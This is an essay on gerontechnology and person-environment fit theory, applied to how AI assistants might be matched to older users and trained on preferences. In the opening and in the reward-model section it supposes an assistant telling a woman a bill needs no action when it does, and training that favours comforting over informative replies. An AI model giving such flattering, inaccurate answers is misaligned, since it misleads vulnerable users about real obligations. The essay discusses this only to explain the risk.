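# Matching AI assistants to older adults, and whether the principle extends to aligning AI with user needs

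## What is gerontechnology, and what does it match to what?

Gerontechnology studies technology and ageing together to design products, homes and services for older people. Its central idea is that designers should fit a technology to its user, instead of leaving the user to do all the adapting. Researchers developed this idea for houses, vehicles, telephones and alarms. AI assistants are a newer case, and a stranger one because they hold conversations with their users and increasingly act for them.

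An 82-year-old woman who lives alone, hears poorly and has a tremor in both hands might get a letter from her health insurer that she can't understand, and ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, whether she owes anything. This kind of use is now ordinary. OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life* (2026) includes a confusing letter or bill among its examples. The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) reports research by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, which found that generative AI use in that age group rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025.

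The assistant could suit this woman in many ways. It could take speech instead of typing, answer in short sentences, keep a note that her daughter handles the bank, or be brisk if she dislikes chatter. It could also tell her the letter is nothing to worry about, which she might like best of all, even though she has thirty days to pay. Can fitting a technology to its user work as a model for aligning AI systems with people whose needs and preferences differ this much? Where does that model fail, given that an assistant's goals come from training and no designer simply sets them?

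### The Eindhoven programme

In 1984 a senior social worker visited Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands and asked for engineers to help with the problems of ageing people. Jan Graafmans, a researcher there, traces the field to that visit in *The History and Incubation of Gerontechnology*. He coined the word in 1988 from "gerontology" (the scientific study of ageing) and "technology". An early survey of older people's living conditions sent out 500 questionnaires, a quarter of which came back, and added 30 site visits and some in-depth interviews. It found good products that most people had never heard of, many bad designs, and needs that nothing on the market met. The low response rate makes the survey weak evidence of how common each problem was, but its findings gave the group an agenda. The first international conference followed in August 1991, and an International Society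 for Gerontechnology in 1997.

Graafmans, Fozard and colleagues (1993) subtitled *Gerontechnology* "matching the technological environment to the needs and capacities of the elderly". They defined the field as research on both subjects "for the benefit of a preferred living and working environment", and added medical care adapted to older people. In their view, much existing technology did useful things but had displays and controls that failing eyesight, memory or movement made hard to use. It needed a better interface with the same function. Very little technology addressed the particular troubles of old age, or its opportunities, such as free time for new interests. The distinction between interface and function still applies to the woman with the letter, since speech input changes only her interface and leaves open whether the assistant should explain the bill or pay it for her.

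The Eindhoven group saw five roles for technology. It can prevent decline, as home exercise equipment may; compensate for a loss, as a hearing aid does; enhance life with something new, such as a digital camera; help caregivers, for instance with powered lifting; and improve research on ageing, for instance through brain imaging. *Age and cohort effects in gerontechnology* (Fozard and Wahl, 2012) presents a later grid that drops the research role and crosses the other four with five domains of life, from health and housing to work and leisure. An AI assistant is hard to place in such a grid because a single conversation may compensate for a weak memory, save a daughter some work and be enjoyable.

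The theory rests on three concepts. First, age-related differences in functioning depend partly on surroundings, so a technical change in the environment can make a hard task easy. Second, ability relative to what most tasks demand rises from childhood, holds steady for most of adult life and then declines. Third, "it is harder to unlearn than to learn": long familiarity with one arrangement of displays and controls makes people better at using it but worse at adapting to a different one.

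Experimental evidence has since supported the point about familiarity. Fozard and Wahl describe a study in which Docampo Rama and colleagues had people of different generations operate simulated devices with two styles of interface, the electromechanical style common before the 1980s and the software style that came later. On equally difficult tasks, people who had encountered software interfaces between the ages of 10 and 20 did better with them than older generations, although every group improved with practice. Some of what looks like an effect of age is therefore an effect of birth year, so an interface that suits 80-year-olds today may not suit 80-year-olds in 2050.

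Graafmans and colleagues also claimed that older people differ from one another more than younger people do, because of their genes, illnesses, experiences and ways of living. They gave no data for this, and still sorted older people into three age bands. The claim matters to matching because, if older people were much alike, one design would suit them all.

It turned out to be about half right. *Health Heterogeneity in Older Adults* (Nguyen, Moodie and colleagues, 2021) examined 34 health characteristics in 30,097 Canadians aged 45 to 86. Differences between people grew with age on 17 of them, shrank on 8 and showed no association with age on 9. On a timed test of standing up and walking, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) doubled from 1.7 seconds among people aged 45 to 54 to 3.4 seconds among those aged 75 to 86. The standard deviation of grip strength fell from 12.3 to 9.8 kilograms.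 The sample excluded people in institutions and people with cognitive impairment, so it may well understate the variety among the very old.

The evidence is less clear for mental abilities. Ghisletta (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research*, cites an older review in which 65% of the ageing studies that reported variability found an increase, but only 54 of the 127 studies reported it. An increase can also be an artefact of the test. Green, Shafto and colleagues (2015), in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, assessed 2,680 adults aged 18 and over and attributed the growing spread of scores on two general cognitive tests to a ceiling effect, in which younger people found the tests so easy that their scores bunched near the maximum.

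For a designer, the trend probably matters less than how much people of the same age differ. Ghisletta notes that differences within a group are often larger than differences between groups. Bouma, one of the 1993 authors, concluded in *Foundations and goals of gerontechnology* (2012) that age is "not an interesting variable" in itself. An assistant that adjusted itself to a generic 80-year-old would suit relatively few people of that age.

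### Needs, capacities, preferences and dispositions

If age is a poor guide, designers have to match technology to something else. Writers in the field tend to name several candidates together, and four of them are worth distinguishing.

A *need* is something a person must have in order to live safely and well, whether or not she wants it. The woman with the letter needs to know the payment deadline. A *capacity* is something she can do. She can speak clearly, but her tremor makes typing slow. An impairment is a loss of capacity. A *preference* is what she would choose. She might rather have her letters explained than let software deal with them. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency in how she thinks, feels and acts. She may be sociable, trusting or quick to worry, with her neighbours as much as with a computer. Each calls for different evidence. A hearing test measures a capacity, and asking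 her often reveals a preference, while identifying a disposition takes a questionnaire or long acquaintance. Deciding what she needs usually requires somebody's judgement, which others may dispute.

Fall alarms show how far the four can diverge. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over the age of 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls. In 143 of those falls the person was alone and could not get up. Some kind of alarm was available in 141 of the 143, but in 113 the person did not use it to summon help. Thirty-eight of these falls led to more than an hour on the floor, and in 37 of them the person had not used the alarm.

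Lying on the floor for a long time was associated with serious injury and hospital admission, so the need for help is hardly in doubt. Yet one woman who was wearing her alarm didn't use it "for fear of being taken into hospital", which is a reasonable preference. Another person, who got up unaided after a long struggle, said, "It makes me annoyed if I have to have help." That sounds more like a disposition, although Fleming and Brayne did not measure personality and a single remark cannot establish a trait. In other cases, the problem was capacity. One pendant alarm was out of reach on a bedside table, and severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor.

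So people may leave an alarm unused because they don't want it or because they can't work it, and an observer can't easily tell which. The two problems need different remedies. Fleming and Brayne suggest automatic fall detectors for people with cognitive impairment, who may be unable to call for help, but the same detector would call for help against the wishes of the woman who feared the hospital.

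Dispositions were a late addition to gerontechnology. The 1993 paper has needs and capacities in its title, and its text lists attention to preferences among the things gerontechnology adds to ergonomics, but it contains nothing about personality. Later definitions were broader. *Defining gerontechnology for R&D purposes* (van Bronswijk, Bouma and colleagues, 2009) refers to "aspirations and needs". By 2012, Fozard and Wahl included "personality and self" as one of four groups of age effects of interest to the field, along with the senses and movement, cognition, and motivation and emotion. They reported that traits such as extraversion and openness to experience stay fairly stable through adult life, and stated as an assumption that more open people accept new technology more readily.

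General descriptions of the field now list personality alongside health, housing and mobility, but this doesn't mean the evidence for all four is equally good. For example, the success of a hearing aid doesn't show that an extraverted user needs an extraverted machine.

Writers on gerontechnology describe its aim with different verbs. Graafmans and colleagues *match* technology to older people, van Bronswijk and colleagues *link* it to them, and Bouma, Fozard and colleagues (2007), in *Gerontechnology in perspective*, *harmonise* innovation with an ageing society. "Matching principle" is a convenient label for this family of ideas, not an established law. It combines advice to find out about the user before designing anything with the testable claim that a design brings an extra benefit because it suits this particular user, beyond what it does for everybody. That extra benefit is a *matching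 effect*. Larger print that all readers find easier is good design, but it does not demonstrate a matching effect.

### What an AI assistant is

An alarm pendant does the one thing its designer chose. An AI assistant's behaviour is harder to define, because nobody wrote it out line by line. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and uses billions of adjustable numbers to compute how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers first adjust those numbers until the model predicts well across an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a rude or false one. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements of answers.

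Training on judgements typically starts from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices developers build a reward model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. The standard version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

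Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. They then have the assistant produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Companies now also use other signals, such as AI graders that work from written principles and tasks whose answers a program can check.

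The simplest set-up uses one reward model, *r*, for everybody. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer a long, warm answer and three prefer a short one. Unless the request reveals who is asking, the model cannot tell the two groups apart. It scores the long answer about 0.85 points higher, and training then pushes the assistant towards long answers for all users, including the woman of 82.

Developers and users can also adjust an assistant without changing the trained numbers. One way is through instructions, which are text that the model receives along with the user's words. The company writes some of them, usually out of the user's sight, and the user can add her own, such as a request for short sentences and no jargon. Memory works similarly. The model itself keeps nothing between conversations, so the surrounding software saves notes or past conversations and adds the relevant parts to the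 text the model receives next time. For example, a note that the user's daughter handles her banking would be a line in a file, which somebody could in principle read, correct or delete.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its users and others affected by it need, rather than a flawed substitute. Preference training relies on a substitute because it rewards whatever raters approved of when they compared two answers, and approval is at best partial evidence of need. If hurried raters tended to pick a comforting reply over one that included a payment deadline, training would make comforting replies more common, even though nobody had decided that it should. The makers of a pendant can specify what its button does and check that it works, but the makers of an assistant choose the data, raters and scoring, and then have to test the assistant to learn what tendencies they have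 produced.

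## What makes an environment fit an ageing person?

Researchers developed the theory behind matching for houses before anyone applied it to machines, because older people spend so much of their time at home. Wahl and Oswald (2010), in *Environmental Perspectives on Ageing*, estimate that they spend about three-quarters of the day in or near the home, and cite a German survey in which nearly a third of people aged 65 and over had lived in the same home for more than 40 years. A house that suited its owner at 45 may suit her badly at 85. Environmental gerontology, which grew out of this problem, studies *person-environment fit*, meaning how well the demands and supports of a setting suit the abilities and needs of the person in it.

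Its theorists begin with a formula from the German psychologist Kurt Lewin:

B = f(P, E)

Behaviour, B, is a function of the person, P, and the environment, E. Lewin left the function f unspecified, so nobody can calculate anything with it, but it does exclude explanations that mention only the person or only the setting. If a woman with a tremor can't unlock her phone, her hands are part of the explanation and so is the size of the keys. The American psychologist M. Powell Lawton later added a term, as *Considering Situational Variety in Contextualized Aging Research* (2021) recounts:

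B = f(P, E, P × E)

The product P × E represents an interaction, meaning that the effect of a setting depends on who is in it. In a straight-line version, B = aP − bE + cPE, where B is how well someone manages, P is her ability, E is the demands on her, and a, b and c are all positive. One more unit of demand then changes B by −b + cP. For someone with very little ability that is a loss of nearly b, and the loss shrinks as ability rises. The coefficient c represents the matching effect. If it were zero, easing the demands would help everyone by the same amount, and a designer would gain nothing by finding out who the user is. Lawton's own model is more complicated because it also predicts trouble when demands are too low.

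### Competence and press

Lawton and his colleague Lucille Nahemow published that model in 1973. They use *competence* to mean what a person brings to a setting, including her health, senses, movement and thinking, and *press* to mean what the setting demands of her. *Our Home Is a Muddy Structure* (2021), a study of older people's housing in Ghana, describes press as positive, negative or neutral, with examples ranging from footpaths to crime.

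Suppose a retired teacher lives on the third floor of a building without a lift. At 70 she barely notices the stairs. She is at her *adaptation level*, the point at which a person is so used to a demand that it feels neither strong nor weak. As *Environmental audit scoring evaluation* (2024), a paper on assessing care settings, describes the model, small changes around this point leave a person content and coping, so a broken stair light wouldn't trouble her much.

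At 84 she breaks a hip. The stairs have not changed, but her competence has dropped, so their press is now far above what she can meet. She stops going out and begins to skip meals. The model's terms for this are negative affect and maladaptive behaviour. Her son moves her to a residence where staff cook, clean and bring her tray to the armchair. The model predicts trouble there too, because press can fall too far below her adaptation level. She may grow bored and stop doing things she could still do.

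In this model, a building can only be suitable for a particular person at a particular time. The fit can change even if the building does not. Fozard and Wahl make a similar point about machines, arguing that the way a person and a device interact changes as the person ages and as the devices and customs around her change. *Does welfare technology contribute to security, activity, participation and independence*, a 2025 study protocol, treats the difficulty of using a device in elder care as its press. By that measure, a software update can raise the press overnight, and the strain on a user grows over years as her memory fails.

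The model is weaker on the environment than on the person. *Environmental audit scoring evaluation* notes that Lawton and Nahemow named ways to assess competence but were less specific about settings, and dealt mostly with the amount of press. Without a separate measure of press, a researcher can tell that it was too high only by seeing that the person failed, so "too much press" can't explain the failure. Wahl and Oswald insist that a fair test needs independent information about the person and the environment, such as a record of the person's limitations and a survey of every barrier in her home. They add that assessment methods are still far from any gold standard.

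### Docility and proactivity

In 1968 Lawton and Simon had already proposed the *environmental docility hypothesis*, which holds that the less able a person is, the more her surroundings determine what she does. "Docile" here means easily steered. *Home and Community Environmental Features, Activity Performance, and Community Participation* (2011) restates the hypothesis as the claim that the same demand affects less able people more. A healthy walker can easily step over a high kerb, but someone with a walking frame may have to turn back. If the hypothesis is true, changes to a setting affect the frailest people in it most, whether those changes help or harm them.

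Docility makes older people sound rather passive, and Lawton came to think this picture was incomplete. In 1989 he added the *proactivity hypothesis*, which holds that older people also change their surroundings to suit their own wishes, by rearranging a home or leaving it for a better one. *The Elderly in Context*, another of his papers, describes people who accept support in one part of life to keep their autonomy in another, for example by sharing housing. Someone might share a kitchen and bills to avoid moving into an institution.

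Wahl and Oswald describe research on older people with irreversible sight loss, who used less of the space outside, and even inside, their homes. This gave them a stronger sense of control over the smaller world that remained, though an outsider might record only decline. An engineer who set out to restore their full range of movement might have been solving a problem they had already solved in their own way. Wahl and Oswald complain that researchers have relied too much on docility and too little on proactivity, and so have tended to portray older people as pawns of bad environments.

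### Fitting what a person prefers

Lawton's model compares what a setting demands with what a person can do, while the gerontologist Eva Kahana's *congruence model* compares what the setting offers with what the person wants. A residence with wide doors, no steps and a busy social programme could suit a woman's abilities and still be a poor fit because she values privacy and dislikes having her time organised. Kahana expected people to try to improve the fit, either by changing the setting or by revising their view of what they need.

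*Toward a model of person-environment congruence* describes a questionnaire built on this idea. It covers 15 aspects of a setting, and for each one it assesses how the person perceives the place, what she would prefer and how much the matter means to her. One simple way to combine such ratings, offered here as an illustration, is

misfit = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ − pᵢ|

where s is the setting as she sees it, p her preference and w the importance she gives it, added up over all the aspects. If she rates the privacy of her residence at 2, would like 5 and gives privacy a weight of 3, it contributes 9 points of misfit. If the residence offers slightly more activities than she wants, 4 against 3, and she gives them a weight of 1, they contribute a single point. A manager who cut the programme would achieve little, and one who put a lock on her door might achieve a lot.

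However, the score also falls when she lowers her hopes. Most older people say they are satisfied with their housing when asked in general terms, but their answers are only loosely related to its actual condition. A Spanish study that Wahl and Oswald cite found a correlation of −0.36 between people's opinion of their home and its need for repair, so the need for repair accounted for about 13% of the variation in their opinions. Some of the satisfied people presumably had good reasons, such as forty years of memories in the same rooms, but others may simply have stopped expecting repairs, and a congruence score does not distinguish between the two groups.

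Frances and Abraham Carp combined the two approaches in 1984. In their *complementary-congruence model*, a setting should meet basic needs by making up for what a person lacks, and higher-order needs, such as privacy, by matching what she prefers. *Ageing and person–environment fit in different urban neighbourhoods* (2005) applied this model to people aged 51 to 80 in several city districts, and added social needs. The fit was better in the more pleasant districts, especially for higher-order needs such as privacy, comfort, familiarity and favourite activities. The model offers little guidance when a person's competence and preferences call for different settings, as they did for the woman who didn't use her alarm because she feared the hospital.

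### Why the best fit is not the most comfortable

Training material for practitioners sometimes comes close to treating the least demanding setting as the best one for an older person. Elite Learning's *TX Physical Therapy 28-Hour Ebook Cont…*, a continuing-education text for physical therapists, distinguishes a zone of maximum comfort, in which the environment supports people's existing abilities, from a zone of maximum performance potential, in which it challenges them to improve. It advises modifying homes to bring people into the zone of comfort. Its example is a grab bar, which makes a bathtub with a high edge less demanding for a resident with uncertain balance.

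An environment can compensate for an ageing person's lost abilities, but in Lawton and Nahemow's model, a setting that demands slightly more than the person's present competence can also bring out latent abilities and new learning. Wahl and Oswald, in *Theories of Environmental Gerontology* (2016), find it "somewhat disappointing" that later researchers have paid less attention to this than to compensation. On this view, the best fit is slightly more demanding than what is comfortable. A retired teacher might do better in a residence where she cooks twice a week, and finds it tiring, than in one where she never cooks. Compensation is surely still right for a bathtub, since nobody should practise balance by risking a fall.

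This is a claim about what can happen, and the right amount of challenge will depend on the task. A demanding setting makes most sense where failure does little harm (a burnt omelette rather than a missed dose of heart medicine), where practice improves the skill, and where the person cares about keeping it. The same applies to the woman with the insurer's letter. An assistant could tell her the deadline straight away, or it could first help her find where such letters usually put it, which is slower and mildly annoying but may leave her able to read the next one. Flattery is at the opposite extreme, because it offers comfort but no benefit.

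### Three criteria for a technology

*Psychological Principles of Successful Aging Technologies* (Lindenberger, Lövdén and colleagues, 2008) turned this line of thought into criteria for judging devices. It started from a theory of successful ageing by the psychologists Paul and Margret Baltes, which treats health, memory, attention, knowledge and possessions as *resources*. Old age brings more losses than gains, and people who manage well do so in three ways. *Selection* is concentrating on some goals and dropping others, by choice or because a loss forces it. *Optimisation* is acquiring and refining the means to do well at the remaining goals. *Compensation* is finding another way to keep up something that a loss threatens. A gardener with bad knees might give up her allotment and keep the balcony, learn more about growing tomatoes in pots, and buy a long-handled trowel.

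Attention is especially scarce in old age because the body starts to need more of it, so an older person who is concentrating on her footing has less to spare for a machine. In an earlier experiment, Lindenberger's group taught young, middle-aged and older adults a memory technique until they could recall about 10 to 12 words out of 16 in the right order. The participants then heard new lists while sitting, standing or walking along narrow tracks. They remembered fewer words while walking, and the loss grew markedly with age, most of all on the more complicated track. The older participants were unusually fit, so the effect in the general population is probably larger.

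#### Net resource release

A device must free more resources than it takes to operate, and many aids fail to do so. Lindenberger and colleagues give the example of an electronic notepad meant to support memory, whose complex instructions the user has to memorise. They see the same problem in older hearing aids with several manual settings for different surroundings. Hearing took less attention with the aid, but operating it took more than the user had saved, and many owners left it in a drawer. Later models that adjust themselves are more likely to save more attention than they take.

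A device's net benefit can be measured objectively or judged by its user, and both matter. People decide whether to use a device by how much they feel it saves them, which may differ from the measured saving. An evaluation also has to consider effects beyond the task the device is for. In one study, young and older men walked on a treadmill through virtual museums and had to learn the way from the entrance to the bistro. Holding a handrail made no difference to the young men's navigation, but it helped the older men learn the route better, even though it gave them no information about the route. The handrail steadied their walking, which, in Lindenberger and colleagues' interpretation, freed attention for navigation.

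That result is also a small example of the P × E interaction, since the same support helped one group and not the other. It shows a match to an age group, but not yet to an individual.

#### Person specificity

A device should suit its particular owner. Because people of the same age differ so much, Lindenberger and colleagues treat knowledge of the average older person as only a starting point, and say the device must then learn its owner's competences, habits and preferences.

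Their best evidence comes from research on memory cues. A good cue is *compatible*, meaning it points to something the person already connects with the action, and *distinctive*, meaning it doesn't also bring several other actions to mind. A ringtone that everyone in the room uses is not distinctive. In experiments by the psychologist Mäntylä, college students wrote down three properties of their own choosing for each of 504 words. When they got these properties back as cues, they recalled 459 words immediately and 327 a week later. Cues written by somebody else worked far less well. Older adults also benefit from writing their own cues, though somewhat less. So if a user thinks of a task as "ring Anna about the bank", that reminder may work better than "financial task due".

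Customising the device conflicts with net resource release, because a user who has to program all her own cues spends effort on it and may give up before the benefits outweigh that effort. Lindenberger and colleagues propose that the device learn about the user instead. It would start from a model of the average user, add any facts she chooses to enter, and then observe her routines over a long period, preferably beginning well before she needs help.

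They illustrate this with an imaginary Ms. Miller, who receives a phone-like device on her 90th birthday. For years it only registers that she calls one daughter each morning and goes to the hairdresser on Saturdays. At 94 she begins to forget things, and the device starts to prompt her. This annoys her at first, but she gets used to it, and her relatives admire her independence. One morning, when she is ill and the device has not moved, it rings, gets no answer and calls the hospital. The story is a design proposal, so her eventual contentment isn't evidence. The design also depends on monitoring her for four years before the device becomes much use, which the calculation of mental effort doesn't take into account.

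#### Proximal and distal evaluation

An evaluator's verdict on a device can depend on the time span and range of activities considered. *Proximal* effects are short-term effects on the task at hand, while *distal* effects appear later or elsewhere in the person's life. Lindenberger and colleagues' main example is satellite navigation, which gets people to their destination now, but if they never find their own way, their sense of direction may deteriorate from disuse. They cite brain scans of London taxi drivers that link the size of the posterior hippocampus, an area involved in navigation, with experience of a city that is hard to navigate. They speculate that long reliance on satellite navigation might shrink such areas.

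The taxi driver findings link demanding navigation to a difference in the brain, but they don't show that the device does damage. Two years later, Nehmer, Lindenberger and Steinhagen-Thiessen (2010) were more careful in *Aging and Technology*, describing harm from constant use of navigation systems as conceivable but unproven. They also cited a long-running Seattle study in which later generations were worse at mental arithmetic than earlier ones, although their thinking was generally better. Nehmer and colleagues consider pocket calculators in schools the probable cause. That is plausible, but schools changed in many other ways over the same decades.

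Distal effects can also be good. A device that supports a person but leaves her something difficult to do may develop abilities she would otherwise not use. Lindenberger and colleagues want technology to keep daily life close to an optimal level of challenge, or "just below the maximum manageable level of task difficulty". Brain and behaviour can still change with experience in old age, though less than earlier in life. Nehmer and colleagues add that information technology is well suited to this because, unlike a handrail, it can raise or lower its support for each user.

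### A worked example

An invented case shows how the criteria combine. An 82-year-old woman used to spend 12 minutes a day checking pill boxes and hunting for appointment cards. A reminder system saves her that time, but operating it takes her 15 minutes a day in the first week and 3 minutes a day after that.

In the first week she loses 3 minutes a day, or 21 in all. From the eighth day she gains 9 minutes a day, so she is ahead by the end of the tenth. Over a year the net release is 358 × 9 − 21 = 3,201 minutes, or about 53 hours. Anyone who tested the system for a week would reject it, and she might too, especially if the early effort felt greater than it was. Her neighbour has an excellent memory and would save only 2 minutes a day. Because upkeep takes 3 minutes a day, he would lose a minute every day he used the system.

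Suppose that relying on the system weakens her unaided memory, so that she loses time on everything it does not cover, such as names and the whereabouts of her glasses. Suppose also that this loss rises steadily from nothing to 12 minutes a day by the end of the year. The total loss is about 2,190 minutes, so she still gains roughly 1,000 minutes over the year. But after nine months the daily loss passes 9 minutes, and from then on every day is worse than if she had never started. An evaluator would approve the system based on the whole year but not based on December alone. Switching it off then would not solve the problem, because she would lose its help at once and regain her memory slowly, if at all.

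Real reminder systems may have no such effect, or a much smaller one. If they do have one, a designer could make the system pause so she can try to remember before it prompts her. This would free up fewer minutes in the first month but might free up more in the twelfth. For a user with advanced dementia, the pause would probably be pointless and perhaps distressing, so the amount of challenge also needs to match the person.

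### How much support the theory has

The evidence for person-environment fit is fairly wide-ranging but limited. Wahl and Oswald report on a review of studies from 1997 to 2006 that related the home environment to outcomes such as falls, daily activities and the need for help. Twenty-one studies at least partly supported a link between disability and barriers or hazards in the home, and four did not. The links were strongest in studies that compared the barriers with the person's limitations. These counts don't show how large the links were.

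ENABLE-AGE, the biggest test they describe, surveyed 1,918 people aged 75 to 89 who lived alone in cities in Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Hungary and Latvia. The researchers combined each person's functional limitations and the barriers in their home into an accessibility score. Both people with fewer accessibility problems and people who found their home meaningful and useful were more independent and had a better sense of well-being. The number of barriers alone was not related to healthy ageing in this way. The pattern was similar in all five countries. Oswald, Wahl and colleagues concluded in *Relationships between housing* (2007) that professionals should negotiate home modifications with older people rather than prescribe them.

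This appears to fit the theory, since a barrier should matter only to someone it hinders, but the accessibility score includes the person's limitations, and people with more limitations are less independent in any home. Some of the link between poor accessibility and dependence would therefore appear even if housing made no difference. To find the interaction between limitations and barriers, a researcher has to test what remains after removing the separate effects of each. Wahl and Oswald concede in their 2010 chapter that the environment might explain nothing more once researchers had measured functional limitations thoroughly.

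Fit also seems to matter more for some activities than others. Among older people with visual impairments, it mattered more for the complex tasks of living independently than for basic self-care. Wahl and Oswald suggest this is because people try hard to maintain basic self-care even in a bad setting. In 2010 they knew of no study on how the physical home affects dementia-related disorders, so the theory was untested on some of the people for whom docility should be greatest.

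By 2016 they judged the empirical support for Lawton's theory "considerable" in the areas of daily independence, well-being and depression, but still found it difficult to estimate the environment's effect relative to those of personal characteristics and social surroundings. This is partly because people and their homes shape each other for decades. A vigorous person may have moved to an accessible flat because she was organised enough to plan ahead, so her independence would be both a cause and a result of the good fit. Surveys taken at a single moment can't separate cause from result, and they reveal even less about adaptation over time, as *Psychological heterogeneity and residential demands in early-stage aging* (2026) acknowledges of its own data. The handrail experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters decided when a man could hold the rail, but it measured only one task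 in a laboratory.

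## Does matching technology to impairments help, and how can one tell?

Some phones can ignore a second tap that follows too soon after the first. This removes many errors for a woman whose tremor often makes her strike a key twice, but it may also remove letters that a fast typist meant to type. To decide who should get this adapted keyboard, a designer needs results for people with and without a tremor, on both the standard keyboard and the adapted one. The table gives three invented sets of results. Each figure is the average number of boxes on a form that people fill in correctly in five minutes.

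| Pattern | Tremor, standard | Tremor, adapted | No tremor, standard | No tremor, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone equally | 10 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Helps some people more | 10 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| Crossover | 10 | 16 | 20 | 11 |

People with a tremor go from 10 to 16 in every row, so a trial that recruited only them could not distinguish the patterns. If the adapted keyboard helps everyone equally, or helps people with a tremor more but still helps everyone else a little, the designer should make it the standard one. The crossover is the only pattern in which each group does best with its own version.

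A positive P × E term in Lawton's formula means that people gain by different amounts from the same change. This is also true in the "helps some people more" row, so a positive term doesn't show that people need different designs.

Pashler and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, proposed a test of the claim that pupils learn better when teaching suits their personal style, for example through pictures for "visual learners". Researchers sort learners by style, randomly assign the learners in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same exam. The claim passes only if the best method for one group differs from the best method for another. Pashler and colleagues found no adequate evidence of such a difference.

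They did accept that pupils have fairly stable preferences about how to study. In one experiment they describe, students' stated preference for words or pictures predicted which kind of help they chose in an electronics lesson, but had little if any relation to their measured abilities. A designer who asks older people which keyboard they like may likewise get an honest, consistent answer that doesn't predict how well they will type.

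Cost creates an exception. If an adapted keyboard is expensive and does nothing for people without a tremor, it makes sense to find out who has a tremor and buy the keyboard only for them. Pashler and colleagues concede this point in a footnote. The exception applies less often to software because an extra copy is nearly free, although somebody still has to maintain each version.

### How accurate the match must be

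Even a real crossover is useful only if the designer can tell who belongs in which group. Suppose a right match gains a user g compared with the best common design, and a wrong match loses her l. If a share a of the matches are right, the average gain is

a × g − (1 − a) × l

which is positive only when

a > l / (g + l)

In the crossover row, if the two groups are equal in size, the standard keyboard is the best single design for everyone, averaging 15 boxes against 13.5 for the adapted one. Giving the adapted keyboard to someone with a tremor gains 6 boxes, and giving it to someone without one loses 9. Matching therefore helps only if more than 9/15, or 60%, of the people who receive the adapted keyboard have a tremor. At 90%, they gain an average of 4.5 boxes, and at 50% they lose an average of 1.5.

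A test can be quite good and still miss this threshold. Software that infers a tremor from people's typing might be right about 80% of those who have one and 80% of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, 200 of whom have a tremor, it would correctly pick out 160 people and wrongly pick out another 160. Only half of the adapted keyboards would go to people with a tremor, and users as a whole would be worse off than if everyone had kept the standard version. An assistant that guesses at impairments from how people write could have the same problem, because most impairments are uncommon among its users.

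The required accuracy also depends on how easily the user can undo a wrong match. If she can switch back so quickly that she loses only 1 box, it drops from 60% to 1/7, or about 14%. If the assessment itself sets each recipient back by the equivalent of 1.5 boxes, it rises from 60% to 10.5/15, or 70%. So a designer who can't improve the assessment may do better to make the change easy to undo, but the user has to notice that something is wrong and know how to undo it, which a person with dementia may not be able to do.

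### Why a fit score can mislead

Many researchers have no experiment and instead calculate a single score for fit, such as the gap between what a setting offers and what a person wants. These difference scores are common in research on fit, but *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) argues that they have numerous methodological problems.

The misfit score can make matching appear to help when it has no effect. Suppose every resident of a care home wants a privacy rating of 5, and well-being simply rises with the privacy a resident has, s. Each resident's misfit is then 5 − s, so residents with lower misfit will be happier. More privacy would help all of them, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the home should find out what each person wants.

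Subtracting one rating from another also magnifies measurement error. If two ratings have the same spread, the same reliability r (the share of their variation that isn't error) and a correlation of k, the reliability of their difference is (r − k) / (1 − k). With r = 0.8 and k = 0.6, half the variation in the difference is error, even though both ratings are fairly reliable. Edwards (1994) points out that modest reliability and a positive correlation are common in practice.

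The remedy in Edwards (2007), *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, is to keep the person and the environment separate. With s for what the setting offers and p for what the person prefers, a researcher can estimate

outcome = b₀ + b₁s + b₂p + b₃s² + b₄sp + b₅p²

A squared misfit score, (s − p)², is the special case of the full equation in which b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ equals b₅, and b₄ is −2 times b₃. Anyone who uses the score assumes these constraints hold, and therefore that too much of something is exactly as bad as too little. A researcher can test these assumptions by fitting the full equation. This still can't show what caused what, so the best evidence comes from experiments.

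### Interfaces built from a motor test

In *Automatically generating user interfaces*, Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld describe SUPPLE++, a program that designs an interface for each user based on a one-time test of their movement. In the test, the user points at targets, drags objects, picks items from lists and clicks repeatedly. The program uses the results to predict how long the user would take to operate each kind of control, then searches the possible layouts for the one with the shortest predicted time. A window for choosing fonts has more than a thousand trillion possible layouts, and the search can take from a few seconds to about 20 minutes.

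In a preliminary study, one woman completed tasks with her personal interface that she could not do at all with the standard one. The other participants saved an average of 20% of their time, but the results ranged from 43% faster to 3% slower.

A larger experiment compared 11 people with motor impairments, including cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries, with 6 people without. Each participant used three versions of three settings windows. One version copied or resembled ordinary commercial software. SUPPLE++ generated another from the participant's measured abilities, and a related program, SUPPLE, generated the third from the participant's preferences. The researchers had elicited these preferences with a separate tool, Arnauld, by repeatedly having each participant choose between two pieces of an interface. *Improving the performance of motor-impaired users with automatically-generated,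 ability-based interfaces* (2008) reports that the participants with impairments were about a quarter faster and made 73% fewer errors with the ability-based version than with the ordinary one.

In a fuller analysis of the experiment, the time saving was 28% for participants with impairments and 18% for those without. Both groups were fastest with the ability-based version, so the group-level result resembles the "helps some people more" row.

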